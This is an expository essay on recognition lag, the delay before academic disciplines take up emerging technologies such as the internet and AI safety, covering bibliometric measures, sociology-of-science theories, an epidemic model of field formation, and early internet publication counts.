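# How quickly academic disciplines recognise emerging technologies, and what slows the uptake of AI safety

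## What counts as recognising a technology, and how the delay is measured

Engineers and computer scientists tend to publish first on a new technology, since many of them built it. Sociologists, lawyers and philosophers follow, sometimes a year or two later and sometimes decades later, and ask questions the builders seldom do, such as who is responsible when the technology causes damage. The time a discipline takes to respond to a new technology is its recognition lag. The measured lag depends heavily on what one counts as a response and the date one counts from.

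For artificial intelligence (AI), the lag has practical consequences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some of the missing evidence concerns institutions, liability and human behaviour, which computer scientists do not usually study. If a discipline that does study them needs ten years to take up a subject, its evidence will arrive after governments have made their choices.

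### Disciplines, emerging technologies and AI safety

A discipline is an academic field with its own departments, journals, training and career ladder. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the word more loosely in *What Is AI Safety?*, applying it to any recognisably cohesive community of researchers, though they invite readers who think a discipline needs departments to say "field" instead. The stricter sense is more useful for studying delay, because departments and career ladders may be among its causes.

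The standard definition of an emerging technology comes from Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*. They collected 12 earlier studies that tried to define the term and distilled five attributes from them:

- **Radical novelty.** The technology fulfils its purpose by a different basic principle from the one people used before, or carries an existing principle into a new domain.
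- **Relatively fast growth.** It grows quickly in comparison with other technologies in the same domain, whether one looks at papers, patents, money or firms.
- **Coherence.** A community of practitioners forms around it and holds together, and the technology separates from the older ones it came out of.
- **Prominent impact.** It could considerably change the economy and society, or at least one domain within them.
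- **Uncertainty and ambiguity.** Most of that impact lies in the future, and people disagree about the technology's likely uses and meaning.

Nine of the 12 studies mentioned impact and only two mentioned novelty, so the list combines attributes from different studies rather than recording a consensus. The last attribute bears most directly on delay, because a scholar who writes early must describe effects that have mostly not happened yet.

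AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing unintended or catastrophic harm. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social harms of AI. People in these fields dispute all three boundaries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, which would include most of AI ethics. They add that the boundary determines whom politicians treat as experts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two communities that both want "aligned" systems but disagree about what the word means.

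Because of these disputes, a count of AI safety papers means little without the definition behind it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, used a narrow definition centred on highly capable systems, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It then compared its labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections. It classified 81% of the papers they had labelled ethics as ethics, but only 27% of those they had labelled safety as safety, mainly because Roytburg and Miller's definition included general work on making models robust and explainable. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, deliberately used very broad criteria and counted about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023.

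### Using, mentioning and studying a technology

A search for "artificial intelligence" in titles and abstracts may well return papers that adopt AI as a method, papers that only mention it, and papers that study its consequences. An ecologist might train a neural network to count birds in photographs without having any opinion about AI. A management scholar might open an abstract with a remark about the age of AI, then report a survey of hotel staff. A law professor might ask who should pay when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian.

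*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) draws a similar distinction between discussing AI, adopting it and developing it, and points out that earlier studies based on word searches could not show which of the three was growing. Those searches measure what is usually called engagement, meaning any mention in a title or abstract. Recognition is narrower, and requires a discipline to treat the technology as a proper subject for its own research. Anyone who claims that a discipline has recognised a technology must state how much published work is enough, since one article by one law professor does not amount to recognition by the discipline of law.

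A discipline can adopt a technology quickly without recognising it. Its researchers may use machine learning for half their statistical work, for example, and publish nothing on how machine learning affects society. Treating adoption as evidence of recognition would understate the delay in disciplines that are slow to recognise a technology.

### What the databases miss

Most of the numerical evidence on lag comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, citations and authorship. It uses bibliographic databases, which record each work's title, authors, year and outlet, usually its abstract, and often the works it cites. Web of Science and Scopus, the two older commercial databases, select the journals they cover. OpenAlex is newer, free and much larger. Google Scholar searches the web for documents that contain references.

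An author may cite a work to build on it, to attack it or out of politeness. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom instead of who cites whom, partly because they regard citations as a noisy signal of how a field receives an idea.

Web of Science covers some disciplines much better than others. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) cites a check of the work that British universities submitted to the 2001 national research assessment. Web of Science held 89% of the outputs in biomedicine, 35% in social science and 13% in the arts and humanities. Within social science, coverage ranged from 20% for political science to 50% for psychology. Books are the main reason for these differences. According to *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus* (2015), humanities scholars publish books more often than scientists do, and books count for more than articles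 in their careers. Web of Science and Scopus have both since added books.

Databases miss journal articles too. *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) looked only at highly cited English-language journal and conference papers, which should be the easiest to find. Web of Science still lacked 28.2% of those in the humanities, literature and arts, and Scopus lacked 17.1%. Both databases also over-represent English, according to *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024).

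A bigger database helps, but it can still have large gaps. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) found nearly twice as many works in OpenAlex as in Scopus, and more than three times as many in some categories. But *Beyond openness* (2025) found that OpenAlex held only about 1.5 million of the roughly 6.5 million articles from 734 Chinese journals it includes, with coverage again worse in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences.

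AI safety has the same problem for a different reason. Much of the work first appears as preprints (papers posted online before peer review, or without it), as company reports, or as posts on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mainly peer-reviewed work and acknowledge that their method leaves out a significant part of the field. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints on purpose, because nobody has refereed them and because counting a preprint and its later conference version would count one paper twice. Those are good reasons, but their count omits a philosopher who has spent ten years writing about alignment only in preprints and forum posts.

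Keyword searches also make errors, both by including irrelevant papers and by missing relevant ones. "Alignment" can refer to lining up two medical images, as Silva points out, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that "AI" sometimes stood for autoinducer, a signalling molecule in bacteria. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words for AI combined with "safe", "robust" and "align" and their variants, and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading, they kept 383 of the total, about one in seven.

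Searches also miss papers that use other names for a technology. A scholar who wrote about "cyberspace" or "computer-mediated communication" in 1992 may never have used the word "internet", so a search for that word will date the discipline's recognition of the technology too late.

Searching only abstracts also misses many articles that use AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues checked their results against the full text of about 348,000 articles in the journal *PLOS One*. They found AI methods in 2.1% of the articles when they searched abstracts and 7.6% when they searched full texts. The gap was wider in the social sciences and humanities, at 2.4% against 11.2%. Both measures rose over time, which suggests that abstracts can still help show when growth began. But between the years up to 2019 and 2020–2024, the share roughly quadrupled in abstracts and only about doubled in full texts. Part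 of the apparent growth in abstracts came from authors becoming more willing to mention AI there.

### Four measures of the lag

The simplest measure is the year of a discipline's first paper on the technology. It is fragile, because that paper may come from a single unrepresentative author, and the year can change if the data omit one journal. It also makes large disciplines look faster, because they have more authors and so a greater chance that one of them will write about the technology early.

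The year in which sustained growth begins is a more reliable marker. Castro-Torres and colleagues mark the point after which a field's use of AI rose for five years in a row. This filters out chance rises, but a discipline whose work on chatbots began to grow in 2023 cannot pass the test until the figures for 2027 are available.

To find the halfway year, the researcher chooses a period, collects every paper the discipline published on the technology in that period, and identifies the year by which half of them had appeared. The researcher can use a table like the one that Rice (2005) compiled for the word "Internet" in five databases, in *New Media/Internet Research Topics of the Association of Internet Researchers*. Rice divided each year's papers by the total for all years to make databases of very different sizes comparable.

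The last measure is the share of a discipline's current publications that concern the technology. Using a share corrects for the growth of academic output as a whole. Rotolo and colleagues put the growth of Scopus at 4.9% a year from 1980 to 2013, a rate that doubles a topic's paper count in about 15 years even if interest in it stays flat. Silva's ten AI conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a subject there could nearly triple its papers without increasing its share. A share doesn't give a date, so measuring a lag requires choosing a threshold, such as 1%, and finding the year in which the share first reaches it.

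These measures can give very different results. Suppose a technology goes on sale in 2000, and law and sociology each produce 1,000 papers a year in total. Legal scholars publish ten papers on the technology every year from 2001 to 2010. Sociologists publish none until 2006, when they publish 20, followed by 40, 60, 80 and 100 over the next four years.

| Measure | Law | Sociology | Quicker or more engaged |
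|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 2001 | 2006 | Law |
| Start of five straight years of growth | None | 2006 | Sociology |
| Halfway year, 2001–2010 | 2005 | 2009 | Law |
| Share of output in 2010 | 1% | 10% | Sociology |

Law's halfway year is four years earlier than sociology's, but sociology's current share is ten times law's. Sociology's recent growth counts against it on the first measure, because each new batch of papers makes the halfway year later. If the researcher had stopped in 2008, sociology's halfway year would have been 2007, even though its early behaviour would have been the same. The choice of threshold matters just as much. Law reaches a 1% share five years before sociology, but sociology passes 5% in 2008 and law never does.

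Researchers do mix these measures up. Rice compared his percentages for communication journals with lower ones from an earlier search by Kim and Weaver, and attributed the gap to entries added to the database between the two searches. Databases do add entries for past years, and Rice was right to warn that figures for recent years need time to settle. But Kim and Weaver's five yearly percentages add up to only about 30. Shares of a fixed body of papers would add up to 100, so they must have divided by something else, probably all the articles the journals published each year. If so, much of the gap came from comparing two different measures.

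### Choosing the starting date

Measuring the delay also requires a starting date, and most technologies have several possible ones. The first computers on the ARPANET, the American military-funded network from which the internet grew, exchanged messages in 1969. CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, released the Web's software to the public in 1993. About half of American adults were online by 2000. A sociological study of the internet published in 1995 therefore came 26 years after the first of these dates, two years after the second and five years before the third.

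Even the date of invention can be hard to determine. Rotolo and colleagues recount the history of wireless, which began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It later carried telegraph signals to lighthouses, then voices, and eventually computer data over Wi-Fi. At each step, the technology was radically new to the people who received it, even though physicists already knew it.

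Each start date implies a judgement about what scholars should have done. Counting from invention is unfair to sociologists, because a new device has almost no users to observe. Counting from mass use is fairer to disciplines that study behaviour, but it suits AI safety badly. AI safety research aims to prevent harms before they spread, and counting from mass use leaves out the years when prevention was possible.

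The choice of starting date matters less when comparing how disciplines respond to a single technology. If law responded in 2001 and sociology in 2006, the gap is five years whatever the starting date, and some studies count from the first discipline to respond. In comparisons between technologies, however, the choice of starting dates can distort the result. If someone measures the response to the internet from the ARPANET in 1969, but the response to large language models (the systems behind chatbots, trained on vast amounts of text) from the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, those dates alone will make today's scholars look decades quicker than their predecessors.

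## Theories of how disciplines respond to new subjects

If sociologists take up a technology five years after lawyers do, the reason may be the questions sociologists learn to ask as students, whose approval they need, disputes over what belongs to sociology, or how seldom they meet anyone who works on the technology. Historians and sociologists of science have proposed mechanisms of all these kinds. Few of them set out to explain speed, so what their theories imply about it is partly inference.

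### Puzzles and reputations

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their careers on "normal science", solving puzzles modelled on some earlier achievement, which he called a paradigm. A physics student works through standard problems in Newtonian mechanics, then looks for new problems that resemble them. This makes research efficient, because nobody has to defend the foundations in every paper. But scientists also neglect problems they can't frame as a familiar puzzle, and Kuhn observed that some of these are socially important.

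Kuhn's account implies that a discipline will adopt a technology quickly if it helps with existing puzzles, but will be slow to recognise it if studying it requires new ones. An economist can treat AI as a fall in the cost of certain kinds of work and start modelling it at once. It is harder to fit the question of whether people could lose control of an AI system into a standard economic model, so economists are likely to take it up later.

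Kuhn thought that a discipline stops neglecting a subject when researchers repeatedly fail to solve their paradigm's own puzzles and lose confidence in it. A technology that appears outside a discipline seldom causes such failures, so the discipline could neglect it for a long time. Kuhn thought that new paradigms usually came from people who were young or new to the field, and he took seriously the physicist Max Planck's remark that new ideas win when their opponents die. However, his examples came from the natural sciences, and he doubted that much of social science had paradigms. Where several schools compete, researchers share no single set of puzzles that could exclude a new subject.

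Richard Whitley, a sociologist at Manchester Business School, was more interested in how scholars earn their reputations. *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?* (Foss, 2007) explains that he treated the sciences as work organisations. They differ in whether their members agree on which problems are interesting, how to approach them and who ranks highest. Whitley described these differences with two scales. Mutual dependence is how much scholars need particular colleagues to use their results and accept their problems as important. Task uncertainty is how much scholars disagree about what to study and what their results mean.

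Foss likens economics to physics, where researchers depend heavily on one another and largely agree about what matters. A young economist who writes about a subject that senior colleagues consider marginal therefore takes a serious risk. Once those colleagues change their minds, everyone else has good reason to follow, so economics papers on the subject should appear late and then increase steeply. A literary scholar needs much less approval from colleagues, so someone in literary studies will probably write about a new technology early. But that article gives the rest of the discipline little reason to join in, so the subject would make up only a small share of its output.

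### Arguments over what belongs

Scholars also openly dispute whether a subject belongs in their discipline. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) called scientists' efforts to set science apart from other activities "boundary-work". Philosophers had long looked for a principle that separates the two, but Gieryn asked what scientists gain by making this distinction. He found that it helps them win authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and keep politicians out of their research.

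Scientists draw the boundary of science differently depending on the rival they face. One of Gieryn's examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and pursued knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

Boundary-work can delay a new subject or speed it up. If the subject comes from people without the usual credentials, members of a discipline may dismiss it as speculation or as somebody else's job, and early authors will struggle to publish. If it brings money and prestige, the same people may decide that it was always part of their discipline. The theory is hard to test because it can explain either outcome afterwards. A fair test would have to establish what a discipline stood to gain or lose before looking at how it responded.

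### Cyberlaw and the law of the horse

In the mid-1990s, American legal scholars argued over whether the internet deserved its own specialty. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, told a conference there on the law of cyberspace that it did not. His paper, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), took its title from Gerhard Casper, a former dean of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school offered no course on "The Law of the Horse".

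Many legal cases involve people selling horses, racing them, treating their illnesses or getting kicked by them. But a student who reads every case about kicking will not learn much about torts, the law of civil wrongs such as careless injury. Easterbrook thought that even a future horse trader should study torts, property and commercial law in general, with examples about cucumbers and cats as well as horses. By the same reasoning, he wanted lawyers to develop sound intellectual property law and then apply it to computer networks.

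His other argument was that lawyers knew too little about computers. Law and economics had earned its place at Chicago because the people who taught it could have held posts in the best economics departments, but nobody at the conference, he said, had comparable standing in computer science. He thought lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false, including his own, which he expected to be out of date in five years, "if not five months".

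The law was already behind on photocopiers. Courts had disagreed about when researchers could copy journal articles, and the Supreme Court had split four to four on the question. Easterbrook saw little hope that lawyers could fit copyright to a machine that kept changing when they had not managed to fit it to one they understood well.

He still proposed that legislators make existing rules clearer, create property rights where none existed, as with internet domain names, and help people bargain over the rest. To make bargaining easier, he suggested that every file could carry its own terms for copying and payment, which computers would read and apply automatically.

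Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and former colleague of Easterbrook's, had been in the audience. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) accepted Easterbrook's test, that a specialised subject should throw light on the whole of law, and set out to show that cyberlaw could pass it. He began with two examples. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so laws and customs against selling pornography to children work fairly well in shops, but the operator of a website in 1999 could not see who was a child. A shopper would also notice an employee who followed her around writing down everything she looked at, and could shop elsewhere, whereas an online shop could record the same information without her knowledge. In both cases the law and people's attitudes might be the same online, but they had relied on a feature of physical space that the internet lacked.

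Lessig used these problems to build a general account of regulation, in which four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and architecture. Architecture here means the world as people find it, including the parts that other people built. A highway between two neighbourhoods keeps their residents apart even if no law requires it. The equivalent on the internet is code, meaning the software and hardware that determine what a user can do. Lessig argued that cyberspace had no fixed nature, because people had written the code and could rewrite it, and governments could push them to do so. Many people at the time believed instead that the nature of cyberspace made it impossible for governments to regulate.

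Easterbrook was right that general law could handle many of the problems new technology raised. For instance, he had compared domain names with trademarks, and in 1999 Congress gave trademark owners a remedy against people who registered their names in bad faith. He was also right to distrust lawyers' technological forecasts. Lessig was right that close study of one technology could teach lawyers something general. Easterbrook's own proposal supports Lessig's point, since a file that enforces its own copying terms regulates people through code. Easterbrook presented it as a way to make bargaining cheaper, while Lessig's account raises questions about who writes the code and which choices it removes. Those questions matter well beyond copyright. Ekstrand (2020), looking back at Lessig's article in *Lessig, Lawrence. The Law of the Horse*, went further: "Cyberlaw taught us everything, actually."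 That gives cyberlaw too much credit, since many online disputes are still decided under ordinary contract and copyright law.

The dispute fits Gieryn's description well. Easterbrook defended a standard that his own school's specialties met, and he told the newcomers, through his talk of dilettantes, that they did not meet it. His argument about horses may still be good, because a boundary can serve someone's interests and also be correctly drawn.

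Easterbrook objected to a separate specialty in internet law, but not to legal work on the internet, which he was doing himself. Using the first cyberlaw courses or journals to date law's response would therefore miss the work of scholars who agreed with him, much as a search for "internet" misses early papers on "cyberspace".

### Movements for new fields

Arguments as good as Lessig's are not enough to create courses, journals and jobs. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, argue that new lines of scholarship succeed much as social movements do, when people organise on their behalf. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that other scholars resist. Interviewed by Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel called the belief that the best new ideas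 drive science comforting but largely mistaken. In his view, the winning ideas belong to people who build alliances to overturn an orthodoxy or hold off challengers.

Frickel and Gross make four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies in their field. Challenging colleagues is risky, and an eminent professor can take that risk more safely than a graduate student can. A movement is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources such as research money, jobs and prestige. It also needs places where its members can spend time with potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. Finally, members have to frame their ideas so that they connect with what other scholars already care about. For example, a campaigner for AI safety might talk to lawyers about liability and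 to political scientists about treaties.

If the theory is correct, a discipline may ignore an important technology for decades because no prominent member has a grievance the technology would help express. Money alone would not end the delay if the discipline's graduate students never met anyone working on the subject. The theory also allows several movements to appear at about the same time. Frickel pointed out to Muehlhauser that social psychology and criminology emerged in the 1930s, and that universities began degree programmes in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s, though he thought these examples far from comprehensive. If such clusters are real, their timing depends partly on events outside any one discipline.

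The propositions are less precise than they first appear. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post on the philosophy of social science, objects that Frickel and Gross list favourable conditions without tracing how particular institutions and networks brought about particular changes. Nearly every discipline has some eminent member with a complaint, so the theory needs to explain which complaints start movements. Frickel acknowledged that case studies of single movements cannot show whether some disciplines produce movements more readily than others, and he wanted researchers to compare disciplines directly.

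Hambrick and Chen (2008), in *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, pay more attention to established scholars. Members of a new field depend on these scholars for posts, journal space and respect, so they cannot simply defeat them. Hambrick and Chen identify three tasks for newcomers: to differentiate their field by showing that existing fields neglect its questions; to mobilise people and build places for them to meet and publish; and to build legitimacy, largely by meeting the scholarly standards of neighbouring fields.

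Two of these tasks are in tension. If newcomers stay too close to existing work, scholars in neighbouring fields can tell them to carry on in their existing departments, which was more or less Easterbrook's advice. If they move too far away, they may look unscholarly. A field should therefore gain admission fastest when its members study neglected questions with respected methods. Hambrick and Chen drew their propositions mainly from one success, strategic management, which grew out of a business-school course in "business policy" that relied on case studies, so their evidence doesn't show how many other fields did the same things and failed.

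### An epidemic model of new fields

Scholars can't resist or support a subject they have never come across. Since the 1960s, some researchers have treated ideas as infections that pass from one scientist to another. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) reviews an early model by Goffman and Newill, in which a scientist picks up an idea from the literature and writes a paper that can then pass it to others.

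Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, divided researchers into four groups. Susceptible researchers (S) could take up the subject but have not yet met it in a way that matters. Exposed researchers (E) have met it and are learning, but have not published on it. Active authors (I, for "infected") publish on it and can pass it on. Recovered authors (R) have stopped. The total is N, and these equations give the rate at which each group changes:

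- dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N
- dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N
- dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI
- dR/dt = γI

The term βSI/N, which appears in the first two equations, is the number of susceptible researchers who become exposed each year. It grows with the number of active authors and with the share of researchers who are still susceptible. The contact rate, β, combines how often active authors meet other researchers with how often a meeting has an effect. New people enter the susceptible group at rate Λ, though for some fields the model uses a fixed number of entrants each year instead of ΛN. The average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years, and the average author then stays active for 1/γ years. The parameter ρ represents the effect of repeated contact with active authors, which can shorten the apprenticeship.

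When almost everyone is still susceptible, each active author exposes about β researchers a year for 1/γ years. Multiplying these gives the reproductive number, R₀ = β/γ, the average number of people one author brings in. A field with an R₀ below 1 dies out unless it has a steady supply of recruits from elsewhere.

Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the cumulative number of authors in six fields:

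| Field | Contact rate β, per year | Apprenticeship 1/κ, years | Active period 1/γ, years | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 13.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The theoretical physics fields have the highest contact rates, and the more experimental ones, prions and nanotubes, have the lowest. Bettencourt and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that a pencil-and-paper technique is easier to pick up than running a laboratory. The model's initial pool of potential authors also differed between fields, from 930 for cosmological inflation to about 30,000 for carbon nanotubes, which drew on several disciplines.

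The contact rate, β, strongly affects timing. Suppose a large discipline has a fixed membership, an apprenticeship takes two years (κ = 0.5), authors stay active for five years (γ = 0.2), and repeated contacts make no difference (ρ = 0). While nearly everyone is susceptible, the number of active authors settles into exponential growth at a rate r that satisfies (r + κ)(r + γ) = βκ. With β = 1, r is about 0.37 a year.

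| Contact rate β | R₀ | Years for active authors to double | Years to grow from 10 active authors to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 20 | 135 |

Halving the contact rate from 1 to 0.5 adds about 14 years. Halving it again adds more than a century, because each author then recruits barely enough people to replace them, and below 0.2 the subject never takes off. A longer apprenticeship causes much less delay. With the contact rate back at 1, doubling the apprenticeship to four years increases the time from 12 years to about 17. So if the model is roughly right, two disciplines whose members are equally open to a subject could respond decades apart just because members of one seldom meet people who work on it.

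The curves fit the data very well, but this is weak evidence that the model is right. The model has five adjustable parameters and four adjustable starting values, and a cumulative count of authors can only rise, so many other models would probably fit such smooth curves too. For quantum computing, Bettencourt and colleagues also set the susceptible group to start growing in 1990, after a long quiet period that the model does not explain. They expected the field to begin levelling off within five to ten years, but it has kept expanding.

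The parameters may not measure what their names suggest. Cosmic strings and cosmological inflation were rival theories in the same part of physics, and about 15% of the researchers who published on either published on both. Yet in the fitted model, a researcher stays active for nearly five years in one field and seven months in the other. Bettencourt and colleagues note that the fit for inflation depends little on the contact rate, so its R₀ of 64 deserves little weight. All six fields also succeeded, and none belongs to the humanities or social sciences. The model is most useful for showing that rare contact could cause a long delay, but it can't establish that this happened or explain why contact was rare.

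Their data show, however, that paper counts can mislead when used to date a field's take-off, because two fields can recruit people at the same pace while their paper counts rise at quite different rates. In each field, the number of new papers in a year was roughly proportional to the number of new authors raised to a power. For quantum computing after its take-off, the power was 1.37, so twice as many new authors corresponded to about 2.6 times as many papers. For prions it was 0.78, so twice as many authors corresponded to only 1.7 times as many papers.

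Researchers can also track a field's formation through co-authorship. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) followed eight fields from their beginnings to maturity and found that small, disconnected groups of authors joined into much larger networks. A subject might have hundreds of papers and still lack these connections between authors.

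### Where the predictions differ

On the epidemic model, disciplines that use AI heavily as a method should begin to study its dangers relatively early, because contact with computer scientists should expose their members to questions about those dangers as well as to AI techniques. Kuhn's account gives no reason to expect this, because a biologist can use AI to solve biological puzzles for a whole career without its consequences ever becoming a biological question.

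The theories also differ on who is likely to write about a new subject first. If Frickel and Gross are right, the early writers should include eminent scholars who can risk offending their colleagues. Kuhn's theory would predict young people and recent arrivals from other disciplines. Whitley's scales suggest that this depends on the discipline, with senior figures leading in economics and almost anyone able to go first in literary studies.

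Rejected papers could help to distinguish between the explanations. Gieryn's theory and that of Frickel and Gross both involve resistance, which should leave traces in hostile reviews, refused appointments and articles on why the subject does not belong. If the cause is normal science or rare contact, few scholars would think of writing on the subject, and editors would have little to reject. A small number of published papers is consistent with either kind of explanation, so researchers also need to know how many people tried to publish.

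The most useful disagreement between the theories is about the effects of funding. If a funder pays for research on a technology's social effects for ten years and then stops, Frickel and Gross's emphasis on jobs and other resources suggests that the work will shrink unless some of its authors have found permanent posts. In the epidemic model, the work will keep growing without the funder as long as each author still brings in more than one other and enough susceptible researchers remain. If Kuhn is right, the grants may produce many papers while the discipline's textbooks and doctoral training change little.

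## Publication counts for the internet, 1985 to 2009

The internet came into wide public use in the mid-1990s, and by 2005 several researchers had counted the academic papers about it. Their counts can be used to compare how disciplines responded to it. The results differ on which disciplines were quick, partly because the researchers searched for different words in different places, and partly because some measured timing and others measured attention.

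### Five databases

Rice, a communication scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made the broadest early comparison. In November 2004 he searched five bibliographic databases for documents from 1985 to 2003 that used the word "Internet" in the title or abstract. The databases covered business, library and information science, sociology, communication and biomedicine. For each database, he calculated what percentage of its internet papers came from each year.

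Adding up those percentages year by year gives the dates below. In library science, for example, 2.1% of the papers appeared by the end of 1993 and another 4.7% in 1994, so the running total passed 5% that year. The 5% mark shows roughly when work on the internet got going, and the halfway mark shows when the bulk of it appeared.

| Database | Internet papers to 2003 | Passed 5% | Passed 50% | Busiest year |
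|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library science | 17,873 | 1994 | 1999 | 1999 |
| Business | 198,000 | 1995 | 2000 | 2000 |
| Communication | 582 | 1996 | 2000 | 2001 |
| Sociology | 2,048 | 1996 | 2001 | 2002 |
| Biomedicine | 17,474 | 1997 | 2001 | 2000 |

Rice thought it made sense that library science and business came first, because the internet had such obvious practical uses in both.

The earliest and latest disciplines are only three years apart at the 5% mark and two years apart at the halfway mark. Counting in whole years distorts gaps this short. The table puts communication and biomedicine a year apart at the halfway mark, but if papers appeared evenly through each year, communication reached it in mid-December 2000 and biomedicine in late January 2001, little more than a month later. On the same assumption, business reached it about nine months before communication, although the table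 gives both the same year.

The early date for communication depends on very few papers. Rice's percentages imply that he found 28 published by the end of 1995, and two more would have moved the 5% mark from 1996 to 1995.

Rice described biomedicine as ahead of sociology and communication, the reverse of the order in the table. He was right in raw numbers, since biomedical researchers had published about 350 internet papers by the end of 1995, compared with about 50 in sociology and 28 in communication. But they went on to publish more than 17,000, so the early papers are only about 2% of the total. Business has earlier dates partly because interest there faded quickly. 2000, the height of the dot-com boom, accounted for 21.5% of its papers, and 2002 for only 9.1%.

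The order also depends on when the count stops. If Rice had stopped in 2000, the halfway year would have been 1998 for both communication and library science, and 1999 for the other three.

Some of the differences may come from the kinds of publication each database covered. The business database covered 8,000 sources, including trade magazines, which can report on a new technology within weeks. The library database included conference proceedings and unpublished research. The biomedical database, Medline, covered journals, where an article may wait a year or more for peer review and publication. That delay could account for much of a two-year gap between disciplines.

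None of the five databases specialised in the work of the engineers who built the internet. *Key Trends in Internet Research Publications* (Bruns, 2010) reports a talk by Clement So, who had found about 94,000 articles in Web of Science by searching for "Internet". Computer science, engineering and telecommunications were among the largest areas, the social sciences came sixth, and only about 1,600 of the articles were in communication journals. According to So, real growth began around 1989. That is five years before library science passed Rice's 5% mark, but the two dates come from different measures, so the gap is only a rough guide to how far ahead the engineers were.

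### Early papers under other names

Communication scholars were studying people's behaviour on computer networks before most of them used the word "internet". *A Semantic Network and Categorical Content Analysis of Internet and Online Media* (Lee, Kim and Rosen, 2009) used abstracts from the Communication Institute for Online Scholarship, as Rice did, but searched for many more terms, including "computer-mediated communication", "cyberspace", "electronic" and "online". Lee, Kim and Rosen discarded irrelevant results by hand, which left 1,277 papers from 1991 to 2005.

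Their yearly counts, which leave out 33 papers on miscellaneous topics, add up to 42 papers by the end of 1993. Rice's search found none that early. If their count stops in 2003, as Rice's did, communication passes the 5% mark in 1994 instead of 1996, and the halfway year is still 2000.

The difference arose because the terms used in abstracts changed. "CMC", short for computer-mediated communication, was among the 50 most common words in 1993, two years before "Internet" joined the list, but had dropped out by 1999. Rice's search therefore missed much of the early work but little of the later work. The wider search also picks up papers on other new media, so 1994 may be slightly too early for the internet alone.

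In the wider search, communication research on the internet began no later than library science research did in Rice's search. This does not show that the two disciplines began at the same time, because librarians may have used earlier terms of their own. A fair comparison would need an equally broad list of terms for every discipline.

### Attention in the journals

Each column of Rice's table adds up to 100%, however many internet papers the discipline published, so the table shows when those papers appeared but not how much of the discipline's attention they took up. Measuring attention requires dividing the number of internet papers by the number of all papers in the discipline's journals, which several researchers did for communication.

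Tomasello (2001) examined five leading communication journals, including *Journal of Communication* and *Human Communication Research*. Of the 961 articles these journals published from 1994 to 1999, fewer than 4% (at most 38) concerned the internet, although Lee and colleagues note that the share rose during the period.

Kim and Weaver (2002), in *Communication Research About the Internet*, searched more widely and found 561 items from 1996 to 2000, in 86 communication-related journals and some books. Rice reports their yearly percentages as 2.3, 5.0, 7.2, 8.4 and 7.5. If these are shares of everything the journals published, as seems likely, the journals carried about 1,850 articles a year, or 21 or 22 each, a normal output for a communication journal at the time.

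The raw numbers are also evidence against Rice's view that later additions to the database explain why his percentages were higher. His search for "Internet" and "World Wide Web" found only about 280 papers for the five years in which the earlier search, using the same two terms, had found 561. Added entries would have raised the number. The two searches probably covered different databases, or different parts of each record.

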